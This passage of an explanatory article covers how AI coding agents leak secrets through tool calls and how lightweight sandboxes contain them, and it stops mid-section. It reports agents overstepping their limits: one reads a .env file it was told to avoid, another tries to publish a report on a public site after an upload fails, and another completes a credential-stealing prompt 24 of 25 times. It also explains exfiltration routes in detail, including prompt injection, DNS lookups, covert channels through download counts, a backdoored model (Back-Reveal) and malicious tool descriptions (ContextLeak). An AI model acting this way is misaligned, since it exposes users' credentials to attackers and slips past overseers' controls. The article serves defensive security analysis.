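# Lightweight sandboxing of AI agents and the leaking of secrets through tool calls

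## What are an agent's tool calls, its context and a lightweight sandbox?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, carrying out the actions the model specifies, such as opening a file, running a command or fetching a web page. Software developers run such agents on their own computers, where the agent can usually reach whatever its user can, including passwords and private files. One way to contain this risk is a lightweight sandbox, which is a set of limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces on the agent's commands. It needs no separate virtual machine.

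Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that talks to a payment service. The agent opens the program's settings file, which contains a key, a string of characters that lets anyone who holds it use the account. Later, the agent tries to fetch a web page, and the developer sees an approval prompt, a dialog for allowing or refusing an action. The developer has already approved a dozen of these and the site's name looks reasonable, so they approve the request without noticing the key near the end of the long address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a web page sends the site the whole address, and that sites commonly log the addresses they receive. Whoever runs the site can now look up the key. This example is invented, but OpenAI has built a defence against this kind of leak into ChatGPT.

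The developer was present and approved the call. Developers disagree about whether a lightweight sandbox adds safety when a person already approves the calls. The answer is less obvious than either side suggests, because an approval prompt and a sandbox do different jobs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, distinguishes permission settings, which control whether an action runs, from isolation, which limits what a command can reach once it is running. Here, the developer's approval let the request go out, but nothing limited where it could go.

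### The agent loop

The program around the model is the harness. It runs the model's tool calls, applies permission rules and shows the approval prompts. A tool call is a structured request by the model for one action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other coding agents work in much the same way:

1. The harness assembles a text and sends it to the model. The text holds standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the arguments each one takes, a note on the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request.
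2. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and its arguments in a fixed format.
3. The harness checks the call against its permission rules. In Claude Code a rule can deny a call, ask the user or allow it; the harness tries the rules in that order and, as Anthropic specifies, the first match wins. If the result is "ask", the approval prompt appears.
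4. If the call passes, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text to the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call in it.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces text, and the harness acts on it. When the model writes a key into a web address, only the harness receives the key at first. The key reaches a third party when the harness, or a program the harness started, makes the request. The approval prompt comes between these two steps. A sandbox acts slightly later, on the command as it runs.

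Tools run in different places, which affects whether limits set by the user's own computer apply to them. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers for developers who build on its models. Other tools come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The sandbox in Codex covers only the tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and Bolin notes that MCP servers must enforce their own guardrails.

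### Context

The model's context is the text that the harness sends it at each step. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the context in Claude Code includes the conversation so far, file contents, command output, the user's standing project instructions and notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions. The agent can add the contents of any file in the project, files elsewhere if the user permits it, and the results of any command the user could have typed.

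Bolin points out that in Codex, each new text the harness sends to the model begins with an exact copy of the previous one, with the latest output added at the end, and that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. In the example, the settings file was still in the context ten minutes later, when the model composed the web address, because the harness had sent it again at every step in between. The harness removes old material only when the text nears the maximum length the model accepts, and then replaces it with a summary. The summary is meant to save room, and a key may well remain in it.

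An agent could therefore leak anything it has read so far in the session, including files it opened before the current one.

### Secrets, exfiltration and prompt injection

A secret is a credential, such as a key, token or password, or any other content whose disclosure would do harm, such as a customer list or an unpublished report. Exfiltration is the movement of data to a party who should not have it. Unless the model runs on the user's own machine, the context goes to the model's provider at every step, and a sandbox does not change this, as Anthropic states in its documentation. This traffic is not exfiltration, because the user accepted the provider as a recipient by choosing it, but it does mean that a secret leaves the computer as soon as it enters the context.

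Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, an email, or a comment in somebody else's code, that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that this happens because the user's request and a web page's content reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the small units of text a model works with), and the model cannot reliably tell how much authority each part deserves. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a badly written program runs them because it mixes data and commands in one string.

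Harnesses do label parts of the text. Bolin lists the roles that Codex assigns, in descending order, as "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant". Each role indicates how much weight the model should give the words. Because weight is a matter of degree, these roles separate data from commands less firmly than a database that keeps the two apart.

Willison also complains that many developers confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into saying something its maker forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, while prompt injection harms the user, who may only have asked for a summary of a web page.

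The strongest models are now less likely to obey a planted instruction, at least on a single attempt, than the "very good chance" Willison gave in June 2025. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first try. After 100 tries by an attacker who adapts, the figure was around 5 to 6%.

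Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, also tested 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models when the harness's automatic safety check was on. With no such check and no approval prompts, the average success rate was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a comparable check, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic commissioned the test, so the comparison between companies calls for some caution. The attacks were also a fixed set that nobody tuned to the models under test, whereas a determined attacker can keep trying. The Gray Swan result, where persistence raised the success rate about fiftyfold, is probably the better guide to what such an attacker could achieve.

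Injected text can also arrive through the user. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt and asked him to run it. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one of its steps sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times. Claude is trained to resist injection by spotting departures from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the prompt himself. This case is awkward for supervised settings, where a person is present to approve tool calls, because that person has already vouched for the instructions.

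### The three conditions for theft

An injected instruction can leak a secret only if the agent can access the secret and send it somewhere. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three conditions: the agent has access to private data, it is exposed to untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to collect the data. An attacker can then plant instructions for the agent to fetch the data and pass it on. Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft.

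A coding agent meets all three conditions in ordinary work, because it reads the project's files, reads web pages and other people's code, and runs commands that use the network. A single tool can also meet all three. Willison cites an MCP server for GitHub, the site where developers store and share code. The server could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read the user's private code repositories, and open public change requests containing private code. He considers the ways to leak data "almost limitless", since any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click can send data out.

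A defence should remove the agent's means of sending data out, because an agent with no private data cannot work on a private project, and an agent that reads nothing from outside cannot look up documentation or install other people's software. Willison's list of products in which researchers had demonstrated thefts of private data runs from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed nearly all of them, usually by closing the route the data had taken. But a vendor can close routes only in its own product, and a user who combines tools from several sources creates new ones. Willison concludes that such users have to avoid combining private data, outside content and a means of sending data out altogether.

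Few developers can follow that advice and keep a useful coding agent. A lightweight sandbox is a more modest measure that restricts file access, to limit the private data an agent can reach, and network access, to limit the ways it can send that data out. Anthropic argues that both restrictions are necessary, because an agent with open network access could send out any key it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access could tamper with files to escape the sandbox and regain network access.

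### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can leak a secret without being attacked. An accidental leak needs only private data, a way to send it out, and a bad decision by the model. Anthropic describes one that nearly happened on its own staff's machines. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the action and referred the decision to the user. Claude was trying to finish its task, and no hostile web page or careless request was involved.

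A single incident doesn't show how often this happens, and there are reasons to expect it to become either rarer or more common. Anthropic expects more capable models to make fewer plain errors but to be better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The model in the opening example could also have put the key in the address because it guessed that the site required it there, and a filter that searches for malicious instructions would then have found none. Limits on where commands can connect apply whatever the reason for the request, and so does keeping the credential out of the agent's reach.

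### Four arrangements, from least to most isolated

People who run agents combine supervision and isolation in different proportions. Four arrangements cover most of the range:

- With approval of every call and no sandbox, the agent has the user's full access to the machine, and a person allows or refuses each action before it runs.
- With a lightweight sandbox and a person present, the agent still works on the user's own machine, but the operating system restricts which files its commands can touch and which network destinations they can reach.
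- With a container, the whole agent, harness included, runs in a packaged environment that has its own view of the files and the network but shares the core of the host's operating system.
- With a virtual machine running unattended, the agent works inside a simulated computer with an operating system of its own, and the person comes back later to look at the result.

In practice, some calls don't need approval. Anthropic recounts that Claude Code launched with a rule that let the agent read files freely but required approval for writing, shell commands and network access. Under that rule, the developer in the example would have seen a prompt for the web request but not for opening the settings file.

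New users of Claude Code also no longer approve actions one at a time by default. In current versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Users who want to approve most edits, commands and network requests themselves have to select Manual mode.

Auto mode is easy to confuse with auto-allow, which is a sandbox setting. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes two settings for a sandboxed agent. Under regular permissions, the user still sees the usual approval prompts, and the sandbox's limits also apply. Under auto-allow, commands run without a prompt because they run inside the sandbox. If a command can't run there, the harness applies its permission rules and often asks the user. Both settings place the same limits on file and network access.

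The question about supervised use therefore has two versions, one in which the sandbox is used alongside the approval prompts and one in which it replaces many of them. In the opening example, suppose the agent had used a shell command to send its request to a site already on the allowlist, the list of network destinations that sandboxed commands may reach. The developer would have had a chance to read the address under regular permissions, but under auto-allow the key would have been sent without a prompt.

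## How do secrets get into the model's context?

In the opening example, the agent read the key because its task led it to the file that held it. Most secrets probably enter the context this way, during ordinary work, and developers' computers hold many. In late 2025 a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole credentials from developers' machines. SC Media reports that GitGuardian, a firm that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, identified 33,185 different secrets in the stolen data, of which 3,760 still worked. Most of the machines held ten or fewer, but about 5% held more than 100.

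### Files in the project

Many projects keep their credentials in a file named .env, a short list of names and values that the program loads when it starts. An agent tends to open this file to find out what the settings are called. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes an agent that has to connect a program to an outside service. The agent needs only the name of the key, but when it reads .env to find the name, it also gets the key itself.

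Roleke, a developer, planted realistic fake secrets in six software projects and placed a program between the agents (Codex and Claude Code) and their providers to log everything the agents sent. When he asked the agents to look around the code and help with setup, each agent sent at least one planted secret in every project on every run. Roleke acknowledges that this request strongly encourages an agent to open configuration files, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work.

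The user usually doesn't get to approve or refuse these reads. According to Anthropic, even Claude Code's Manual mode starts with permission to read, so it opens files in the project without prompting the user.

Some developers try to prevent this with a written instruction. One team told Claude Code, in the project's instruction file, never to read .env. Claude Code read .env anyway and sent its contents to the provider. One case doesn't show how often such instructions fail, but this failure isn't surprising, because the instruction is only text in the context and nothing in the harness enforces it.

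A deny rule is firmer, because the harness checks it before running a call. But jankovd points out in *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets* that many shell commands can display a file, and a user would have to list them all in deny rules. Listing .env in .gitignore, the file that tells the version-control program Git what to leave out of shared code, does not affect what an agent can read.

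McCanna, in *Keeping secrets from Claude Code*, recommends running the agent under a separate user account that lacks permission to open the file containing the secrets. The operating system then blocks any attempt by the agent to read it. The drawback is that programs the agent starts for testing run under the same account and may need the file to work.

### Environment variables

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system gives to a program when it starts. By default, the program passes its variables on to every program it starts. If a developer has stored a cloud password in an environment variable and launches an agent from the same terminal, the agent's commands normally inherit the password, even if they don't need it. The password enters the model's context when a command prints it. A single command can print all the variables, and printing them is a common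 step in working out why a program won't run.

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case from the security company NordLayer in which a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review some proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an outside AI provider.

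The agent then encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, so it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and advised replacing them.

NordLayer sells the monitoring product that recorded these sessions, and TechRadar doesn't name the employer or the assistant. The 10 sessions come from one workplace, so they can't show how common the problem is. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika partly attributes such incidents to agents not retaining rules between sessions. That explanation is only partly convincing here, because the project's instructions did persist, and they directed the assistant to the file. If the team had kept the token in a separate file, the assistant could have done its work in those 10 sessions without reading the other passwords.

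### Logs and command output

A command can also print a secret that nobody was looking for. When a program fails to connect to its database, the error message may include the full connection address, including the password, and a deployment log may list every setting the program started with. Agents read a lot of error messages and logs because they debug by running commands and reading the output.

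In Manual mode the harness may ask before it runs the command, but it doesn't ask again before adding the output to the context. A person who approves a test run has no practical way of knowing that the test log will contain a token.

### Files elsewhere on the computer

Cloud credentials and the keys for logging in to servers are usually stored in the user's home folder, outside any project. An agent might look there after a failed upload to check which account the upload tool is using. Claude Code needs the user's permission to read outside the project, but McCanna observes that the operating system does not enforce this boundary. The agent runs under the user's account, so it can open any file the user can. A lightweight sandbox prevents this only if its settings block reading from the folders that hold the credentials and keys.

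Attackers have already used this access. In August 2025 they published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. According to Docker, the installer looked for a coding agent on the machine, started it with approval prompts switched off, and had it list files likely to hold credentials. The malware then stole the secrets itself. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets stolen in the campaign, but the malware also searched on its own, so that number doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

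### Connectors and pasted text

A connector gives the agent access to a service such as a mailbox or a document store, often through an MCP server. To answer a user's question, the agent searches the service, and the connector returns whatever matches. A search for an invoice could return a long email thread in which somebody shared a password. If the user has to approve the search, the harness can show them the search terms but not the messages that the search will return.

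Restrictions on a connector don't always hold either. In another NordLayer case, an employee wanted pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system, but the MCP connection appeared to block them. It was the employee who looked for a way around the restriction, by asking whether a newly created access token would work, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

Users also paste secrets into the conversation, perhaps to get past a login error. This involves no tool call for the harness to ask about. Noreika adds that engineers often tell assistants to fetch a credential, which also puts it in the context.

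### What happens after the read

The harness resends the context at every step, so the provider of a hosted model receives any secret in it repeatedly until the session ends or a summary leaves the secret out. Approval prompts and network limits applied after the first transfer can affect only where the secret goes next.

Roleke calls the transfer to the provider a leak, which seems too strong for developers working with their own keys. The word fits the NordLayer case better, because an engineer's permission to use a coding assistant doesn't necessarily cover sharing the token for the human resources system with the provider. An organisation that objects to this transfer has to keep the secret itself out of the context, for example by giving the agent a placeholder.

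The secret can also spread on the user's machine, because harnesses save their sessions to disk. *Blacklight* (2026), SpecterOps' guide to the traces that agents leave behind, says an intruder can find credentials from prompts, commands containing credentials, and debugging output there. One developer, rentierdigital, searched a year's worth of these files and found 600 secrets in plain text, in a folder he had barely known existed.

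Agents also copy secrets into their own work. Docker describes an agent copying a key from the context into a generated configuration file, test data or a commit (a saved change to the project's code), because nothing distinguishes the real value from the placeholder that belonged there. If an agent saves a password in the notes it keeps between sessions, it can send the password to the provider again weeks later without reopening the original file.

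### Saved permission rules

The approval prompt can create another copy of a secret. When Claude Code asks to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and the harness then saves a rule in a settings file inside the project folder. The rule is often the exact text of the command, including any password in it. In *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config*, Christian (2026) describes finding the 37 credentials in his own settings during a routine cleanup.

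The file is supposed to stay on the developer's computer. Claude Code adds it to the user's personal list of files for Git to ignore, but GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains that this list isn't copied with the project. A copy of the project on another machine therefore lacks this protection.

In November 2026 Apiiro, a company that sells software security tools, published a search of public GitHub for this file. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* gives the main count as 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 (about 1.1%) held at least one real secret by Apiiro's test. According to Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 011*, a string counted if it matched a known provider's key format or was a password next to a public server address. In either case, an AI reviewer also had to accept it. Apiiro did not try the credentials,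 though one organisation it notified confirmed that its key was live.

Apiiro's widely repeated total of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories also includes secrets from older versions of the file, the settings files that teams share on purpose, and saved agent transcripts. Not all of those secrets came from the "don't ask again" option.

Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026) reports that another firm, GitGuardian, counted differently, looking at everything developers had pushed to GitHub since January 2025, including files they later deleted. The security firm Lakera had earlier searched npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports the results.

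| Count | Where the firm looked | Secrets found | Did they work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apiiro, settings files only | Copies public on 1–3 November 2026 | 1,379 in 1,122 files | Apiiro did not test them |
| Apiiro, wider total | The same, plus file history, shared settings and transcripts | 2,539 in 1,994 repositories | Apiiro did not test them |
| GitGuardian, from Infobae | GitHub, January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 in 23,276 projects | 5,343 worked when GitGuardian detected them |
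| Lakera, from TechTalks | About 46,500 npm packages | Credentials in 33 of 428 settings files | Lakera describes them as live |

All three firms have something to sell, but other sources support their basic finding. Users had reported the problem since August 2025, and Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, agreed that the program has not removed secrets from what it saves. He disputed how the files had become public, arguing that people must have made the exposed copies by hand and committed them, because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when it creates it.

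Most of the evidence contradicts him. GitGuardian examined about 3,000 occurrences, and in every one the secret was in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* adds that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file, so the agent helped publish secrets that its own harness had saved.

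The problem may be shrinking. GitGuardian found that new leaks of this kind fell from 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October, and it doesn't know why. Cherny recommends auto mode, which spares users from maintaining permission rules, but he acknowledged that it could expose secrets in the same way. Scanning files before publication catches only some secrets. Two popular scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files, because a password typed into a command often looks like any other word.

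### Do AI-assisted commits leak more?

GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. It also finds that commits naming Claude Code as co-author leak secrets at twice the baseline rate. AI CERTs, a secondary source, puts the rates at 3.2% for those commits and 1.5% for all commits GitGuardian scanned.

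GitGuardian's baseline is all of public GitHub, which includes AI-assisted commits that carry no co-author label. Its figure therefore doesn't show that code written with an agent leaks twice as often as code written without one, which is how Docker restates it. The baseline also includes different people working on different projects. Someone building a new application on several paid services has more keys to leak than someone correcting a manual, and may also be more likely to use an agent. AI CERTs also reports that the gap narrowed late in 2025.

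Comparing the same developers before and after they adopted an agent would be more informative, but it would still not show how each key reached the commit. A developer can type a key into the code without the agent reading the file it came from. GitGuardian takes the doubled rate as a sign that the human factor remains critical.

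## How can a tool call that looks safe carry a secret out?

In the opening example, the key left inside a web address, where a careful reader could have found it. A secret can also leave in an encoded form that nobody would recognise, or through a series of calls that don't contain it. The problem is older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can see wrong results if the program does its job badly, but there is generally no sign of a leak.

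### Three kinds of channel

Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds, and each has a counterpart in an agent's tool calls.

A legitimate channel is one that the program needs for its work and that an outsider can see. Lampson's example is the bill for a service. The service's owner has to receive a copy, and the program could encode private data in it. For an agent, the equivalent is the argument of a permitted call, such as the address in a web fetch or the words in a search query.

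A storage channel is anything a program can write and an outsider can read, immediately or later. Files are the obvious example, but Lampson shows that even the lock that stops two programs from using a file at the same time can serve as one, because one program can set it and another can test it. An agent can write to many such places, including comments on a public project, commits and shared documents.

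A covert channel is one that nobody meant to carry information. For example, a program can vary how heavily it loads the machine, and another program can detect the changes in speed. An agent can similarly pass on a secret through which permitted calls it makes and when it makes them. Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too, so the term has a wider meaning in current security reports.

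The comparison is limited because Lampson had to assume that the program might be working for its owner rather than its user from the start, whereas a coding agent normally works for its user until it follows an injected instruction. Encoding a key in the timing of calls takes deliberate effort, so an accidental leak will almost always go out through an argument or something the agent writes.

Lampson's surest remedy is to forbid the program from calling any other program. He considers this impractical, and it would leave an agent without tools. His alternative, masking, requires the program to let the customer determine everything it puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer could compute the bill from the owner's published specifications. A harness can do much the same for web fetches by accepting only addresses from a fixed list, so that the model can't compose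 its own. But the model still chooses which listed address to fetch, and that choice can carry information.

### How much one call can carry

Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Take a key of 40 characters, each picked at random from the 62 letters and digits (capitals and small letters count separately). Each character holds log₂ 62, or about 5.95 bits, so the key holds about 238 bits. The number of calls that an agent needs to send it depends on how much of each call the agent controls:

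| What the agent controls | Bits per call | Calls needed for the key |
|---|---|---|
| The text of a web address | 238 or more | 1 |
| One label of a domain name | 315 | 1 |
| Which of 1,024 fixed pages to fetch, where the attacker sees the order | 10 | 24 |
| Which of 1,024 fixed pages to fetch, where the attacker sees only the totals | About 6 on average | 40 |
| Which of two fixed pages to fetch, where the attacker sees the order | 1 | 239 |

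A label is the part of a domain name between dots, and it can be up to 63 characters long. Domain names don't distinguish capitals from small letters, so a label can use fewer symbols than the key does. With 32 symbols, each character carries 5 bits and a full label carries 315 bits.

In the third row, the harness no longer lets the agent write an address. The agent can only pick one of 1,024 pages, so each pick carries 10 bits (2^10 = 1,024). An attacker who runs the site and reads its log in order would get the whole key after 24 fetches. An attacker who sees only how many times each page was fetched would need 40, because the counts don't show the order. The agent could easily make either number of fetches in one session.

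Lampson similarly writes that if the customer restricts the bill's form, the leak shrinks to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it requires more far-reaching measures. At 20 bits per bill, 12 bills would carry the key.

Restricting the form of a call therefore slows a leak more reliably than it prevents one. The delay helps more when the secret is large. An uncompressed customer list of 100 kilobytes would take 80,000 fetches at 10 bits each, which is impractical and would be hard to miss in a log. A six-digit login code holds only 20 bits and would take two fetches. Keys and passwords are closer in size to the login code, because they are designed to be short enough to copy.

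Letting a model pick addresses only from a list works better against accidental leaks than deliberate ones. The model can't put a key in an address by mistake, and if it isn't trying to leak it, it has no reason to encode the key as a sequence of page visits.

The remaining covert channel is hard to close. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply to Lampson by the computer scientist Steven Lipner, who argued that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. For an agent, closing them would mean fetching the same pages on the same schedule regardless of the model's tool calls, which would leave little point in letting it browse. Lampson's more practical suggestion is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. A harness that allowed ten fetches a session from the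 list of 1,024 would cap the leak at 100 bits per session, so an attacker would need three sessions to collect the key.

Lipner's optimism about legitimate channels applies better to a bill than to an agent. A customer can check the few numbers in a bill against a price list, but a search query or a bug report is free text, and no formula gives the correct wording in advance.

### Web addresses and search queries

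Agents read many pages of documentation, and approving each one would be tiresome, so harnesses allow some fetches without approval. Two flaws in Claude Code show how this can go wrong even when the list of trusted sites looks sensible.

The first flaw was in how the harness recognised trusted sites. According to GitHub's *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* (2026), a published security notice, the check was too weak and let Claude Code send requests automatically to domains that an attacker controlled. The harness checked only how an address began, so an attacker could pass the check by registering a longer domain name that started with the same characters as a trusted one.

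In the second case, the harness identified the site correctly. Claude Code had pre-approved Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models and data, for its web-fetching tool. But anyone can open an account there and publish files. GitHub's *Claude Code* (2026), the flaw's official record, explains that Hugging Face counts a fetch of certain files as a download. An attacker who got instructions into the agent's context could have made it fetch files from the attacker's own pages in a pattern that encoded a secret, then read the secret from the download counts. The fetches would not have triggered an approval prompt, and their addresses would not have needed to contain any part of the secret.

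This flaw is a real example of the fourth row in the table. The record classes it as a covert storage channel, rates it as medium severity and lists no known exploitation. It was present from version 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. GitLab credits the security firm Novee with reporting it and notes that users with automatic updates received the fix.

Search queries can carry text out as web addresses do, but they go first to the company that runs the search engine, where an attacker usually can't see them. If the agent's search tool connects to a server that the attacker runs, the attacker can read the queries.

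Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, tested a version of this in which the model itself was compromised. In their attack, called Back-Reveal, an attacker further trains an open model to misbehave when certain words appear, then publishes it as a specialist assistant. The trigger words are ordinary terms from the assistant's field, such as the names of streaming programs or of an Alzheimer's drug. When a user's question contains them, the model reads the stored notes about the user, encodes them and adds them to a request that looks like a documentation search. The request goes to the attacker's server, which sends back a relevant answer.

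Zhang and Pei trained three models in this way, with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, for users in livestreaming, Alzheimer's care and computer science education. They tested each combination on 1,000 questions containing the trigger, and the models read the notes and then made the outgoing request 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. On 5,000 general questions without an intended trigger, models with a one-word trigger misfired up to 1.2% of the time, and those with longer triggers at most 0.3%. Their scores on an ordinary conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a user trying the model would have little reason to suspect it.

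These rates measure how reliably the planted behaviour works once somebody has planted it, not how many published models have been tampered with. The user data was synthetic, and the attack needs a model from an untrustworthy source in a harness that allows requests to any server. The paper also estimates that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of 10 personal details over five turns of conversation by returning answers that prompt the user to volunteer more. That estimate multiplies the measured rates together and assumes the user always continues. If the user has a 50% chance of continuing at each turn, it drops to about 2.6.

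Zhang and Pei also tried two commercial-style filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, which scan retrieved pages for suspicious instructions. The filters did almost nothing to stop plain theft because they checked the text coming back from the server, while the stolen data was in the outgoing request.

### DNS lookups

A command can leak a secret without connecting to the attacker's machine. Before a computer connects to a named site, it uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to look up the site's numerical address. If no nearby server has the answer, the query goes to a server chosen by the domain's owner, who can record the name being looked up. So if an agent looks up a made-up name under the attacker's domain, with an encoded key as the first label, the attacker can receive the key whether or not the name exists.

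Claude Code was vulnerable to this in 2025. To reduce prompts, its harness had a list of shell commands treated as safe to run without asking the user. GitHub's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) describes the list as overly broad because it let an agent read a file and send out its contents, both without a prompt. The flaw, CVE-2025-55284, has a severity rating of 7.1 out of 10.

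Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who found the flaw, used DNS for the second step. The list included common tools for checking network connections, which look up whatever name the agent gives them. They change nothing on the user's machine, which is presumably why they seemed safe. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4, after which such commands needed approval again.

Judging a command only by what it does to the computer misses the data it sends out. A lookup changes no files, but it sends its argument outside the computer, and that argument can contain a secret. A web fetch can leak a secret in the same way through the address it requests, though most people would describe it as reading.

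### Images that load automatically

Some leaks can happen without a tool call. Many chat programs display images in the model's answer by requesting them from the addresses the model wrote. If the model puts private text in an address, the user's own program sends that text out as soon as the answer appears.

In June 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for email and office documents. An attacker could exploit it by sending an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something related, it could retrieve the email together with private material and write an answer with an image whose address contained that material. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

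Microsoft had two defences against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, and the page that displayed the answers loaded images only from approved domains. The researchers got around the first defence by writing the link in a less common format that the filter missed. They got around the second by routing the request through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on the approved list and would fetch outside addresses. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customers had been affected.

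An approval prompt would not have helped, because the harness shows one for tool calls, and it was displaying the answer that triggered the request. A coding agent in a plain text terminal doesn't load images, but one built into an editor or browser might.

### Arguments to other people's tools

A tool that somebody else wrote, such as an MCP server, receives whatever arguments the model gives it. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, set out three conditions that a malicious tool must meet to steal an agent's context:

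1. The agent chooses the tool.
2. The agent passes the context to it as an argument.
3. The tool's code sends the argument on to the attacker.

Earlier attacks focused on the first and third conditions. The second is harder to meet, because a tool normally can't access the conversation and receives only what the model sends it.

The researchers trained a small language model to write names and descriptions for such a tool. They simulated 800 users, each with a request, an earlier conversation and three to five legitimate tools, and added the malicious tool to each list. A description scored zero if the agent ignored the tool and one point if the agent chose it. It could earn up to one more point depending on how closely the argument the agent passed to the tool matched the context the attack was meant to steal. Over 300 rounds, the model learned to write descriptions that got the agent to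 choose the tool and pass it text close to that context.

These descriptions present complete information as something the tool needs to work properly, without explicitly requesting the conversation. Many legitimate tools also need complete information. Four detectors, one of them built specifically for MCP servers, missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions.

In tests with 200 new simulated users, agents running the same model as in training chose the malicious tool in 92% of tests aimed at the user's request, 89% of those aimed at the conversation history and 86% of those aimed at the list of installed tools. When they chose it, they copied the request almost word for word. Agents running six other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, chose it in 56% to 85% of tests.

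The result was much lower for a real product, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 tests. When it did, it passed on most of the conversation. That rate is still high for a tool that had no legitimate need for the conversation. A more careful model may not fully explain the lower rate, because Claude Code had 20 tools to choose from, and Jia and colleagues found that the attack weakens as the number of benign tools grows.

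Jia and colleagues also tried the attack on models that others had trained to resist prompt injection. For two of these, the selection rate in the tests on user requests fell from 43% to between 8% and 10%. They attribute the drop to the training, which they say damaged the models' ability to use tools. Their figures support this only weakly. The original model picked the correct tool only 18% of the time, compared with 15% and 17% for the two trained versions, so it was already too poor at the task to show how much the defence would harm a capable model.

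ContextLeak did not test credentials. In most runs, the agent called only the malicious tool, so the context held no file contents or command output. A password the user had pasted into the conversation could have leaked with the history, but not a key the agent had yet to read. ContextLeak suggests future work on a tool that the agent would call after using others.

The user also has to install the tool. Lampson's rule is that if a confined program calls another program the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. Codex breaks this rule because its sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers.

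### Comments and commits

An agent that works on a shared project can leak a secret by writing it in the project. The attacker doesn't need a server to receive it, because the project's website stores the secret and shows it to anyone who visits.

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published a set of attacks called "Comment and Control". SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he developed them with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The attacks targeted agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a job automatically when something happens in a project. When a stranger opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code, an agent starts reviewing it. The job gives the agent credentials, and the stranger's text goes into the agent's context.

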